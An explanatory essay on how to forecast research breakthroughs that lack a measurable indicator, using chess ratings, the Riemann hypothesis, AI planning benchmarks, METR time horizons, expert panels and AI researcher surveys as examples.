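# Forecasting When a Research Breakthrough Will Come When Progress Cannot Be Measured and Experts Disagree

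## Why some breakthroughs have no trend to extrapolate

Forecasting a research breakthrough means putting probabilities on the date when someone first achieves a particular result, such as a proof of a famous conjecture or a machine that can plan reliably. A breakthrough either has or has not happened, and it makes possible something that was out of reach. Forecasting is easier when forecasters can find an indicator, a measured quantity whose past values they can extend to the point where the breakthrough should occur. Often they can't find one and have to rely on expert opinion, the record of similar cases and ideas about what has to come first, and the experts usually disagree.

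In the first edition of their AI textbook, published in 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line to predict that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May of that year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) calls this forecast an exception, since most attempts to predict AI progress have not worked well. Nobody could have drawn such a line for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. It stayed open until November 2026, when a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the AI model Claude, announced a proof, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026).

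### What made chess forecastable

The chess forecast rested on the Elo scale, a rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. Ratings on it have a fixed meaning in terms of results. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives the share of points that a player should expect against an opponent rated *x* points lower as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-Bx}}, \qquad B = \frac{\ln 10}{400}$$

so equal players expect 50% each, and a lead of 200 points brings about 76%. Beginners stand near 800 and professionals near 2400, by the figures in *Learning to Play* (2026). Programs can play people and each other, so the same scale covers both.

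On this scale, the programs improved at a steady pace. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) reports that the strongest rose almost in a straight line from about 1500 in the mid-1960s to 3200 in 2011. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) puts the average gain between 1957 and 2019 at 37.6 points a year, with each tenfold increase in computing power adding about 242 points. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no sudden jump between 1984 and 2018 as large as ten years of ordinary progress.

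A rough extrapolation, using a slope known only in hindsight, starts a program at 1500 in 1965 and adds 37.6 points a year. The program reaches Kasparov's peak rating of 2851 after 36 years, in 2001. Whether that is late or early depends on what "superhuman" means. Deep Blue won one six-game match in 1997, which does not show that it was the stronger player overall. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) finds that the highest machine rating passed the highest human rating only in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902.

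So even a good scale leaves room for argument. Around 1990, as Regan recounts, the computer scientist Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded from self-play experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu's team, whose machine evolved into Deep Blue, projected that deeper search would reach a rating of 3400. The outcome fell between the two. But because the teams disagreed about a single number, a few years of results could show which was closer. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, had no such number when he predicted in the late 1950s that a computer would be world champion within ten years. His prediction, which Open Philanthropy lists among other early optimistic ones, was about thirty years too early.

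### Three ways to lack an indicator

A forecaster can lack an indicator because no scale exists, because a scale exists but nobody knows which value on it marks the breakthrough, or because people disagree about what the breakthrough is.

There is no scale for measuring progress toward a proof. A proof is either complete or not, and one that is nine tenths finished may be of little use if the missing step turns out to be impossible. Mathematicians have used computers to check trillions of the points that the Riemann hypothesis concerns, and have found no exception. But there are infinitely many such points, so the count could grow forever without amounting to a proof, and its growth has mostly tracked the speed of computers.

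As developers train language models with more computing power, the models' log-likelihood loss (a measure of how badly they predict the next piece of a text) falls along a smooth curve, which anybody can extend. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that researchers do not have a good understanding of what a given loss implies for performance on future tasks. Forecasters can therefore use the curve to estimate when models will reach a given loss, but not when they will gain a particular ability. Some forecasters instead use the amount of computation that a human brain performs as the threshold, but Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that estimates of that amount span orders of magnitude.

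One can translate such ignorance into years. Suppose that experts know the necessary computing power only to within a factor of a million, and that the computing power behind the leading models grows 4.5-fold a year (an estimate of 2024 by the research group Epoch AI put the growth at four- to fivefold). The possible dates then spread over

$$\frac{\ln 10^6}{\ln 4.5} \approx 9 \text{ years}$$

and that is before anybody allows for growth slowing down, or for the ability depending on something besides computing power.

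Disagreement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most of the work people do, starts with what would count as achieving it. Sarma and colleagues present the objection of critics of AGI forecasts that abilities arrive unevenly. A system may write code like an expert and fail at elementary physical reasoning, and there is no agreed way to combine these abilities into one measure. A system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to the goal or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains. It is fair to reply that a definition requiring human level at *every* task stays coherent however uneven the progress. But such a definition doesn't provide an indicator of progress, because the 80% is still just as hard to interpret. Researchers also disagree about which tests demonstrate planning, which makes progress on that ability hard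 to measure too.

An agreed definition would make general intelligence easier to forecast, and evidence linking loss to particular abilities would do the same for language models. But it is hard to think of any measurement that would let us predict when the Riemann hypothesis will be resolved.

### Probabilities in place of a curve

Where no curve exists, a single year makes a poor forecast, because it hides how unsure the forecaster is. A date distribution gives a probability to every possible date, "never" included. Take an invented conjecture and a forecaster writing in December 2026:

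| Date of proof | Probability | Cumulative probability | Still unproved at the start | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 2028 | 18% | 28% | 90% | 20% |
| 2029 | 18% | 46% | 72% | 25% |
| 2030 | 9% | 55% | 54% | 17% |
| 2031 | 9% | 64% | 45% | 20% |
| After 2031 | 16% | 80% | 36% | |
| Never | 20% | | | |

The second column is the date distribution. Adding it up year by year gives the cumulative curve, which shows the probability that the proof has arrived by the end of each year. The median date is when that curve crosses 50%, which here is some time in 2030. There is no average date, because "never" has no numerical value, which is one reason forecasters quote medians. A forecaster who put more than half the probability on "never" would have no median date either.

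A conjecture may never be proved, either because it is false or unprovable or because people give up on it. Forecasts can easily leave out this possibility. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked each machine learning researcher they surveyed for three points on a cumulative probability curve, then fitted a gamma distribution to those points. A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so the fitted forecasts could not represent a respondent's belief that the event might never happen.

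The hazard rate is the chance that the breakthrough happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If $p_t$ is the probability for year *t* and $F_{t-1}$ is the cumulative probability at the end of the year before, then

$$h_t = \frac{p_t}{1 - F_{t-1}}$$

In the table, 2028 and 2029 each have an 18% probability but different hazard rates. By the start of 2029, 72% of the probability remains, so that year's hazard rate is 18/72, or 25%. The drop in 2030 would make sense for a forecaster who expects one promising approach to have succeeded or failed by then.

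Forecasters also need to check their forecasts against events. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. If someone gives a 30% chance to each of fifty separate events, about fifteen should occur. A single breakthrough cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated. Calibration is also not enough, because someone who answers every question with the same long-run average can be perfectly calibrated without showing which events are more likely than others.

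A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a grade. The most common is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared gap between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = (f - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. The forecaster in the table gave a 64% probability to a proof by the end of 2031. If one arrives by then, the score is (0.64 − 1)² = 0.1296. If none does, it is 0.64² = 0.4096. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes the probability is *q* but states *f* expects a score of $(f-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest when *f* equals *q*. The same cumulative curve can also be scored at the end of 2027, 2028 and so on,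 but the extra scores add little evidence because a single event determines them all.

### Statistics and judgment

Forecasting methods are broadly either statistical or judgmental. Statistical methods start from data, and the most common one is extending a trend. Judgmental methods start from people's opinions, which forecasters collect through interviews, surveys, tournaments and prediction markets (where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens).

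Forecasters have good reasons to prefer statistics to expert judgment when both are available. Grace and colleagues cite a long-running study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude extrapolation. They also note that progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been regular over long periods, even though individual breakthroughs are unpredictable. People's efforts produced some of that regularity. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, began as an observation, but the semiconductor industry adopted it as a roadmap. Firms then worked to keep up with it, whereas mathematicians have no comparable schedule.

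Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked forecasting specialists which methods for forecasting AI deserve priority. They used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then respond again. Of 32 people invited, 15 took part, and 12 of those scored the proposed questions and methods from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. Extrapolation averaged 4.07 for importance, against 3.38 for expert elicitation (structured questioning of experts), 3.18 for prediction markets and 2.99 for forecasting tournaments. Combinations of statistics and judgment scored highest, at 4.52. Only five to eight people scored each of these methods, so gaps of a few tenths mean little. The panel also rated the question of how effective long-term forecasting of AI can be, giving it 4.1 for importance but 2.13 for feasibility, the lowest feasibility score of any research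 question.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say the hard part of extrapolation is finding an indicator that has enough data behind it and also signals something decision-makers care about. They report that no metric of progress exists for high-level machine intelligence, the point at which machines do every task better and more cheaply than people. In such cases forecasters have to rely more on judgment, whatever its record elsewhere. Even the statistics that remain depend partly on judgment. A forecaster can measure how long past conjectures took to prove, for instance, but somebody has to decide which conjectures resemble the one in question.

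### Who needs a date, and what a wrong one costs

Government officials, investors, research funders and the heads of AI laboratories make plans that depend on when a breakthrough arrives. If they expect it later than it comes, Sarma and colleagues warn, dangerous abilities may be in use before anybody has built safeguards. Funding unemployment insurance and building capacity for retraining also take years of legislative and administrative work. If they expect it too soon, they take resources from present problems and may pass premature rules that start-ups, unlike large companies, can't afford to follow. Such rules may also discourage research, and nobody can measure how much is lost.

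Many people conclude that planning for an early date is safer. Being unprepared would cause severe and obvious harm, while early spending on technical staff and ways to test AI systems keeps much of its value if the breakthrough comes late. But planners tend to underrate the costs of preparing too soon, because those costs are widely spread and build up slowly, and people can justify almost any expense by appealing to catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues recommend looking first for measures that are worth having under any timeline. This advice is sensible for cheap measures but less helpful for expensive ones that are useful only if the breakthrough comes soon.

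The median date can be the wrong number to use when planning a safeguard. If a safeguard takes two years to build and work starts at the beginning of 2027, it will be ready at the beginning of 2029. The forecaster in the table has a median date of 2030, but still gives a 28% chance that the breakthrough arrives before the safeguard is ready.

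## Defining the event, with planning in AI as the example

Mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof, so forecasters predicting when a conjecture will be proved usually have the same event in mind. Reliable planning in AI is harder to define. Two forecasters who expect exactly the same developments can give dates ten years apart because one is thinking of a program that stacks blocks in the right order and the other of a robot that runs a household. Their dates mean little until they agree on the criteria for resolution, the ruling on whether the event has happened.

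### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts check the wording of a question with the clairvoyance test. The question passes if a clairvoyant who knows the whole future, including every measurement and document, could answer it without asking what the questioner meant.

The question "Will AI be able to plan by the end of 2026?" fails the clairvoyant test because the clairvoyant would need to know which AI, what sort of plans, how often the plans have to work, and whether the AI may hand the planning to another program. A better version uses PlanBench, a public planning test: "Before 1 January 2027, will a language model working without other software produce valid plans for at least 95% of the 600 block-stacking problems in PlanBench?" The clairvoyant might still ask how many attempts the model gets, or whether a company's unpublished result counts. Question writers can't settle every detail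 in advance, so they usually name someone to rule on the rest.

A question can pass the test and still be useless. The clairvoyant could say exactly how often the word "planning" will appear in company announcements next year, but nobody would learn anything from that about when machines will plan. It is hard to find wording that is precise and also captures what people care about. Planning is a good example because computer scientists have had an exact definition of one kind of planning for decades.

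### Classical planning

That kind is classical planning, in which the planner knows the starting situation and the effect of every action. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, describe a problem by its initial state, its goal and its domain, meaning the facts that can be true and the actions that can change them. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. In symbols, a planner can use action *a* in state *s* only if the preconditions are among the facts of *s*, and the action then produces a new state *s′*:

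$$\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s, \qquad s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

A plan is a sequence of actions that starts from the initial state, satisfies the preconditions of each action and ends in a state where the goal is true.

In Blocksworld, the most familiar domain, a single hand moves blocks around a table. Suppose a blue block sits on an orange one and the goal is to have orange on blue. The hand can unstack the blue block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of blue. Afterwards the hand is holding blue and is no longer empty. The full plan is to unstack blue, put it down, pick up orange and stack orange on blue. Swapping the second and third steps breaks the plan, because the hand is still holding blue when it has to pick up orange.

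A short program can check any such plan, however long, so nobody has to judge whether it is good. This makes classical planning attractive for writing a resolvable question. But the definition leaves out much of what makes planning hard for people. In Blocksworld, for example, nothing unexpected happens, and the effects of every action are specified in advance.

### From PlanBench to competition problems

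Valmeekam and colleagues built PlanBench to test whether language models could do this. A model reads the rules of Blocksworld in ordinary English, sees one solved example and then must solve a new problem. The 600 problems involve three to five blocks and need plans of 2 to 16 steps. The group also made a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names of the actions and facts with misleading words. The structure of each problem stays the same, so the two versions are equally easy for a conventional planning program.

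A version of GPT-3 solved 6.8% of the ordinary problems, and GPT-4 solved 34.3%. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported a best score of 62.6% for an ordinary language model, but no such model reached 5% on the disguised problems.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a "reasoning model" that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. When the group replaced the names with random strings of characters, the model still solved 37.3%.

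The same tests showed how narrow that success was. On 110 larger problems, which needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved only 23.6%. The group also gave it 100 problems with impossible goals. It correctly labelled 27 as impossible and produced a complete, and therefore wrong, plan for 54. Fast Downward, a classical planning program from the 2000s, solved all 600 original problems in about a quarter of a second each.

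Language models have since solved much harder problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each. Some had up to 477 blocks and needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026, solved 245. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 with a limit of half an hour per task. When random strings replaced the names in the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 and GPT-5 solved 152.

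So a general language model narrowly beat a program that specialists built for planning, but the overall lead depends on the choice of domains. Gemini was far ahead in two, Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) and Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts), where plans repeat the same pattern of actions. Over the other six domains, the planner led by 181 tasks to 156. The planner also runs on a single processor, while the language models need clusters.

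Long plans are not always hard to find, either. Corrêa and colleagues found that the leading models produced valid plans of more than 200 steps. But in *SokoBench*, Monti et al. (2026) tested reasoning models on simplified Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes boxes around a grid, and found that performance steadily worsened once a solution needed more than 25 moves. The models and puzzles differed, so the results don't contradict each other. But a forecasting question that sets its threshold by the number of steps could resolve yes or no depending on which puzzle its author picked.

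Planning may not even be a single ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave eleven small open models 1,040 questions about planning problems, of eight kinds. They then looked for the simplest statistical account of which models got which questions right. The best one assumed two abilities, with the chance of a correct answer being the product of two probabilities:

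$$p = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2)$$

Each *θ* is a model's level of one ability, each *b* is how much of that ability the question requires, and *σ* converts the difference into a probability. Because the two probabilities are multiplied, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 95% chance on one part and 20% on the other gets the question right 19% of the time.

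One of these abilities, working out which actions are possible now and what they would change, improved as models got bigger and wrote out longer reasoning. The other, recognizing which situations can be reached at all and what every successful plan must pass through, hardly improved. An average score across both could therefore keep rising even if the second ability did not improve. The largest of these models had 27 billion parameters, so this difference may not hold for the leading models.

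### Retrieving a plan or making one

Some researchers doubt that a high score on such tests would show planning. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) argued that language models retrieve plans instead of making them. They are trained to continue text, and on so much of it that they can rebuild something close to an answer in their training data. Kambhampati called this "universal approximate retrieval". If so, a correct plan is weak evidence of planning. He compared it to asking a job candidate why manhole covers are round. The first candidate to hear the question might have had to reason, but a correct answer today mostly shows that the candidate has studied interview questions.

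The disguised problems test this argument. Changing the names in a problem should hurt a model that retrieves text from its training much more than one that plans, and GPT-4's score fell sharply on the renamed problems. Kambhampati did not think that further training on planning problems would show whether a model can plan, since it might only give the model more to retrieve. Models did worse when asked to check their own plans, because they rejected good plans and accepted bad ones. He recommended having a language model propose plans and a separate, reliable program check them.

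This was a good argument because it could be tested, and its prediction has largely failed for the newer models. His own group described o1 as an approximate reasoner, in contrast to the approximate retrievers before it. Recognising the domains despite the disguise does not seem to explain most of a strong model's success. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning and found that it recognised four of the eight domains, including Sokoban, which it identified from the structure of the rules. With the disguise, it solved seven fewer tasks in those four domains (97 instead of 104) and seven fewer in the four it never recognised (134 instead of 141). If its success had depended mainly on recognition, the losses should have been much heavier in the domains it didn't recognise.

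Researchers still disagree about what happens inside the models. According to *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), the open model QwQ-32B typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of written reasoning to solve a Mystery Blocksworld puzzle, far more than for an ordinary Blocksworld puzzle. That looks like a model working something out, but in *Position* (2025), Kambhampati's group warned against treating such text as a record of thinking and said there was little concrete evidence for doing so.

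Forecasters can avoid this dispute by defining the event by its results, such as the number of valid plans. If they write "genuinely plans, rather than retrieves" into the question, the clairvoyant will have to ask which inner process counts as genuine, and people don't agree on that.

### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has a different objection. In a 2022 position paper and many talks since, he has argued that planning requires a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action. The model also has to work at several levels of detail. Someone travelling from New York to Paris first decides to get to the airport and catch a flight, then works out how to get to the airport, and only at the end moves particular muscles. Nobody could plan the whole trip as a sequence of muscle movements. LeCun thinks machines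 will have to learn such layered models largely from observing the world, and that training on text will not produce them.

He also argues that a system which writes its answer one token at a time will drift into error. If each step goes wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, a plan of *n* steps is right with probability

$$(1-e)^n$$

With a 1% error rate, a 200-step plan comes out right only 13% of the time.

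The usual reply is that models can detect and correct their mistakes, so errors are neither independent nor final. The long plans support this reply. GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps. Under LeCun's formula, the error rate would have to be about 0.04% per step for a plan that long to have a 50% chance of being valid. However, Monti et al. took their Sokoban results as a sign that errors accumulate until the model cannot recover, which is closer to what LeCun expects.

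But none of these scores tests LeCun's main claim. A classical planning problem includes a world model, because the prompt lists what every action requires and changes. Kambhampati makes a similar distinction between knowing how a domain works and assembling that knowledge into a plan that can be carried out. PlanBench supplies the knowledge and tests whether a model can turn it into a plan, while LeCun is mostly concerned with where the knowledge comes from. Defenders of language models can answer that text contains a great deal of this knowledge, and can point to AI agents that already finish long jobs on a computer without anybody writing out the rules.

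### Does time horizon measure planning?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long those jobs are. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and record how long skilled people take to complete them. They have an AI agent attempt each task several times, then fit a curve that relates its success rate to the human time *t*:

$$p(t) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

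The value *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. The slope *β* shows how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where the curve reaches 80%, is ln 4/*β* doublings below *h*. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.7 would have an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. These are hours of human work, and the agent may take much more or less time.

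On 8 May 2026 METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Less than three weeks earlier, the record had been an hour and a half.

Time horizon is a plausible but imperfect proxy for planning. A programmer with three hours of work has to break it into parts, do them in a sensible order and change course when something fails, and an agent that finishes the same job has presumably done something similar. But some tasks take people a long time because there is a lot to read or type. Software also gives quick feedback, so an agent that can run its code and see the error message may get by on trial and error where a robot, or a person organising a wedding, would have to think ahead.

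Time horizon also has no obvious threshold at which to say the event has happened. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) have built forecasts on time horizon, but they write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what horizon would correspond to an AI that can replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. "AI can plan" is vaguer than that, so a threshold for it is at least as hard to choose.

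### Five definitions and their dates

Each of the following is a possible reading of "AI can plan".

| Definition | Did it happen by December 2026? |
|---|---|
| A language model solves at least 95% of PlanBench's 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems | Yes, in September 2024 (o1-preview, 97.8%) |
| A language model solves more of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 competition-style tasks than the best classical planner | Yes, in 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 245 against 234) |
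| The same, with random strings in place of all names | Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly missed it in 2026 (231 against 234) |
| An AI agent reaches an 80% time horizon of three hours on METR's tasks | Yes, in May 2026 (3 hours 6 minutes) |
| A language model, working alone, finds a valid plan whenever one exists and never gives an invalid one | No |

Small changes in wording can change the answers. If the first definition said "AI" instead of "a language model", the answer would have been yes before PlanBench existed, because of programs like Fast Downward. If the fourth required eight hours instead of three, Mythos would have fallen well short in May. The answer to the third depends on three tasks out of 360, and stronger models have come out since, so it may well be out of date already.

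The first definition is a proxy that a system can satisfy before the breakthrough arrives. A forecaster who used PlanBench to judge when AI could plan reliably would have resolved the question as "yes" in September 2024, even though the model that met the definition failed on three quarters of the larger problems. The last definition is too strict, because it requires a guarantee that no human planner could give either. A machine could run a company's supply chain for years without satisfying it.

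People also change their minds about a proxy once a system has passed it. In 2022 Valmeekam and colleagues presented PlanBench as a marker of progress in planning. After o1-preview nearly completed the basic set, the same group argued that evaluations should also consider cost, speed and guarantees of correctness. This was sensible, since o1-preview cost about $42 per hundred problems and Fast Downward cost practically nothing. But a forecaster who had defined the event only as "performs well at planning" would have found that the standard had changed. An exact threshold, fixed in advance, avoids this problem, though people may no longer care about the threshold by the time a system reaches it.

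### Letting a panel decide

Another approach is to leave the concept somewhat vague and specify who will judge it. In a panel resolution, a stated group of people decides at a later date how the question resolves. The clairvoyant can then answer by knowing how the group will vote, without needing to know what "AGI" means.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses this device in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research. About once a month, the experts answer five or six questions and explain their reasoning. About 60 superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public also answer. The institute began the surveys in June 2025, plans to continue them for three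 years, and pays prizes for accuracy.

The institute settles questions with published data when it can. When there is none, it plans to ask the panel for its best estimate on the resolution date. Some questions combine outside evidence and judges. LEAP asked, for example, whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Clay institute's reports decide whether there is a solution. If people found it with AI's help, five mathematicians in the field vote on whether the AI's contribution was original and important, and whether the solution would probably have been impossible without it. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, so this rule applies to its proof in November 2026, though the Clay institute's report can come well after the proof.

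For AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute asked in spring 2026 how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. If that happens at all, the median expert expected it in 2050. The institute told panelists to define AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. Panelists still have to decide which tasks are useful and how to compare performance in, say, law or management. A footnote in the institute's announcement gives a different standard, a system that beats "the top human performance" on "the vast majority" of such tasks. That is stricter about the level of performance but looser about the share of tasks.

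### The 23% that was not a probability

Panel questions are also easy to misread. In LEAP's first survey, panelists read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow progress" scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the "moderate" one, it can do almost all jobs of up to five days. In the "rapid" one, no human freelancer can outperform it, and automated researchers finish years of work in days, weeks or months. The institute then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say in December 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario.

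The first version of the white paper by Murphy and colleagues reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario. The institute's post *Introducing LEAP* called it a 23% chance of the scenario itself, leaving out that panelists only had to pick the closest of three. Readers objected to both points. The institute corrected both documents, which now say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". One reader compared the mistake to confusing a candidate's expected share of the vote with the chance of winning. A candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win.

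The two quantities can be far apart. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has probability *q*. If it happens, a share *a* of the panel will say so, and if it doesn't, a share *b* will say so anyway. The expected share is then

$$S = qa + (1-q)b$$

If *a* is 60% and *b* is 20%, an expected share of 23% implies a 7.5% probability of rapid progress. If *a* is 70% and *b* is 5%, the same share implies a probability of about 28%. LEAP did not ask for *a* or *b*, so nobody can calculate the probability from the published share.

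The correction can't fully repair the result either, because some panelists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress instead of the vote they expected. The scenarios were pages long, and even Murphy and colleagues called the answers probabilities in the original white paper. If some panelists did misread the question, the 23% averages answers to two different questions. The institute had a good reason to ask about votes. It can count them in 2030 and score the forecasts, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was really rapid. Researchers could ask panelists for both their own probability and the vote they expect, and score only the vote forecast.

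Even a well-understood panel question measures opinion. Most panelists might not accept that AGI exists until a year or two after it does, or they might announce it too early after an impressive product launch. The result also depends on who is on the panel. The rapid-progress question described the panel as 40% computer scientists, but Murphy and colleagues reported that they made up 22% of the experts who responded. If the panel changes a lot by 2030, the institute intends to recruit a new one with the mix stated in the question.

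Judges can also change their standards without noticing. A system that would have astonished the panel in 2025 may seem ordinary in 2030, after five years of using slightly worse ones. LEAP tries to prevent this by tying its definitions to 2025. Its AGI definition compares AI with professionals in that year, and its scenarios count an ability only if it costs no more than a 2025 salary. That should help, although a panelist voting in 2050 will have to remember or look up how well lawyers performed in 2025.

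## Asking experts for dates

Once the event is defined, forecasters can ask experts for dates through an expert elicitation, which can be anything from a short online form to a long workshop with a trained facilitator. The longest-running one for AI is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016 (352 respondents), 2022 (738), 2023 (2,778) and 2024 (1,580). It asks researchers when machines will be able to do particular things, from folding laundry to solving a famous open problem in mathematics, and when they will be able to do everything.

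### Choosing whom to ask

The date a survey produces can depend on which experts it includes. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote to four groups in 2012 and 2013 and asked by what year there would be a 50% chance of a machine being able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2050 among both the 100 most cited AI authors and members of the Greek AI association, but 2040 among people who had attended conferences on AGI. The conference attendees had the highest response rate (65%, compared with 10% for the Greek association) and gave 72 of the 170 responses, which helps explain why the overall median was also 2040.

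AI Impacts selects experts by where they have published rather than picking them by hand. In 2016 and 2022 it surveyed people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues expanded the list to six publication venues and looked for the email address of everyone who had published in them in 2022 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They found 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 15% of those people responded.

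A response rate as low as 15% biases the results only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. Grace's *FAQ* describes several attempts to prevent that. The invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress". In a pilot, people who were offered $50 responded more often, so the team offered it to everyone. About 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey.

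The team also looked up details of people who had not replied. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate, and people who took their first degree in Asia at 84%. The second group matters more for the dates, because respondents who studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, machines better and cheaper than people at every task) 11 years earlier than the rest. A representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

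None of this can correct for who becomes an AI researcher. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may contain too many people who are optimistic about the field. Somebody who thinks machine learning is a dead end is unlikely to spend years getting papers into NeurIPS, so reminders will not bring that person into the sample.

### Three points from each person

The survey used two versions of its question to get three points on each person's cumulative curve. The fixed-probability version asked in how many years there would be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that HLMI is feasible. The fixed-year version asked how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The software randomly assigned half the respondents to each version and kept them on it throughout.

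It also gave most questions to only some respondents, which kept the survey short. In 2023, 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI and 774 for the full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

Grace and colleagues had to clean the raw answers. They converted the entries of people who typed a calendar year, such as 2033, where a number of years was needed. They also removed the answers of another 196 people whose probabilities fell over time. Cumulative probabilities cannot fall, because an event that has happened by 2033 has also happened by 2043. Seven of the 196 gave numbers that added up to 100%, so they had probably read the question as asking about three separate periods.

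Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the median answer to each question in the 2023 survey:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

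The dates experts give depend on whether the question sets a probability and asks for the year, or sets a year and asks for the probability. They depend even more on whether the question asks about tasks or occupations.

### Fixing the probability or fixing the year

People asked to name a date (the fixed-probability question) put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence at 20 years. People asked to name a probability (the fixed-year question) gave only a 30% chance at 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40 years. Grace and colleagues found the same twofold gap after fitting and averaging everyone's curves, with 17 years for the fixed-probability question and 34 for the fixed-year one. Respondents got one version or the other at random, so the gap is very unlikely to come from differences between the people. It also appears in forecasts of much more ordinary events. The median answer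 to the fixed-year question implied a 50% chance that a retail salesperson's job would be automated by 2043, but about 85% of answers to the fixed-probability question gave an earlier date.

Nobody has established why this happens. One plausible reason is that a fixed-probability question asks when the chance will reach 50% and then 90%, which presumes that it will, whereas respondents to a fixed-year question can easily express doubt by typing a small number. People also like round figures (every median date in the table is a multiple of five), and a respondent with only a vague sense that HLMI is "a few decades off" may type 20 without checking what that implies about the years before and after.

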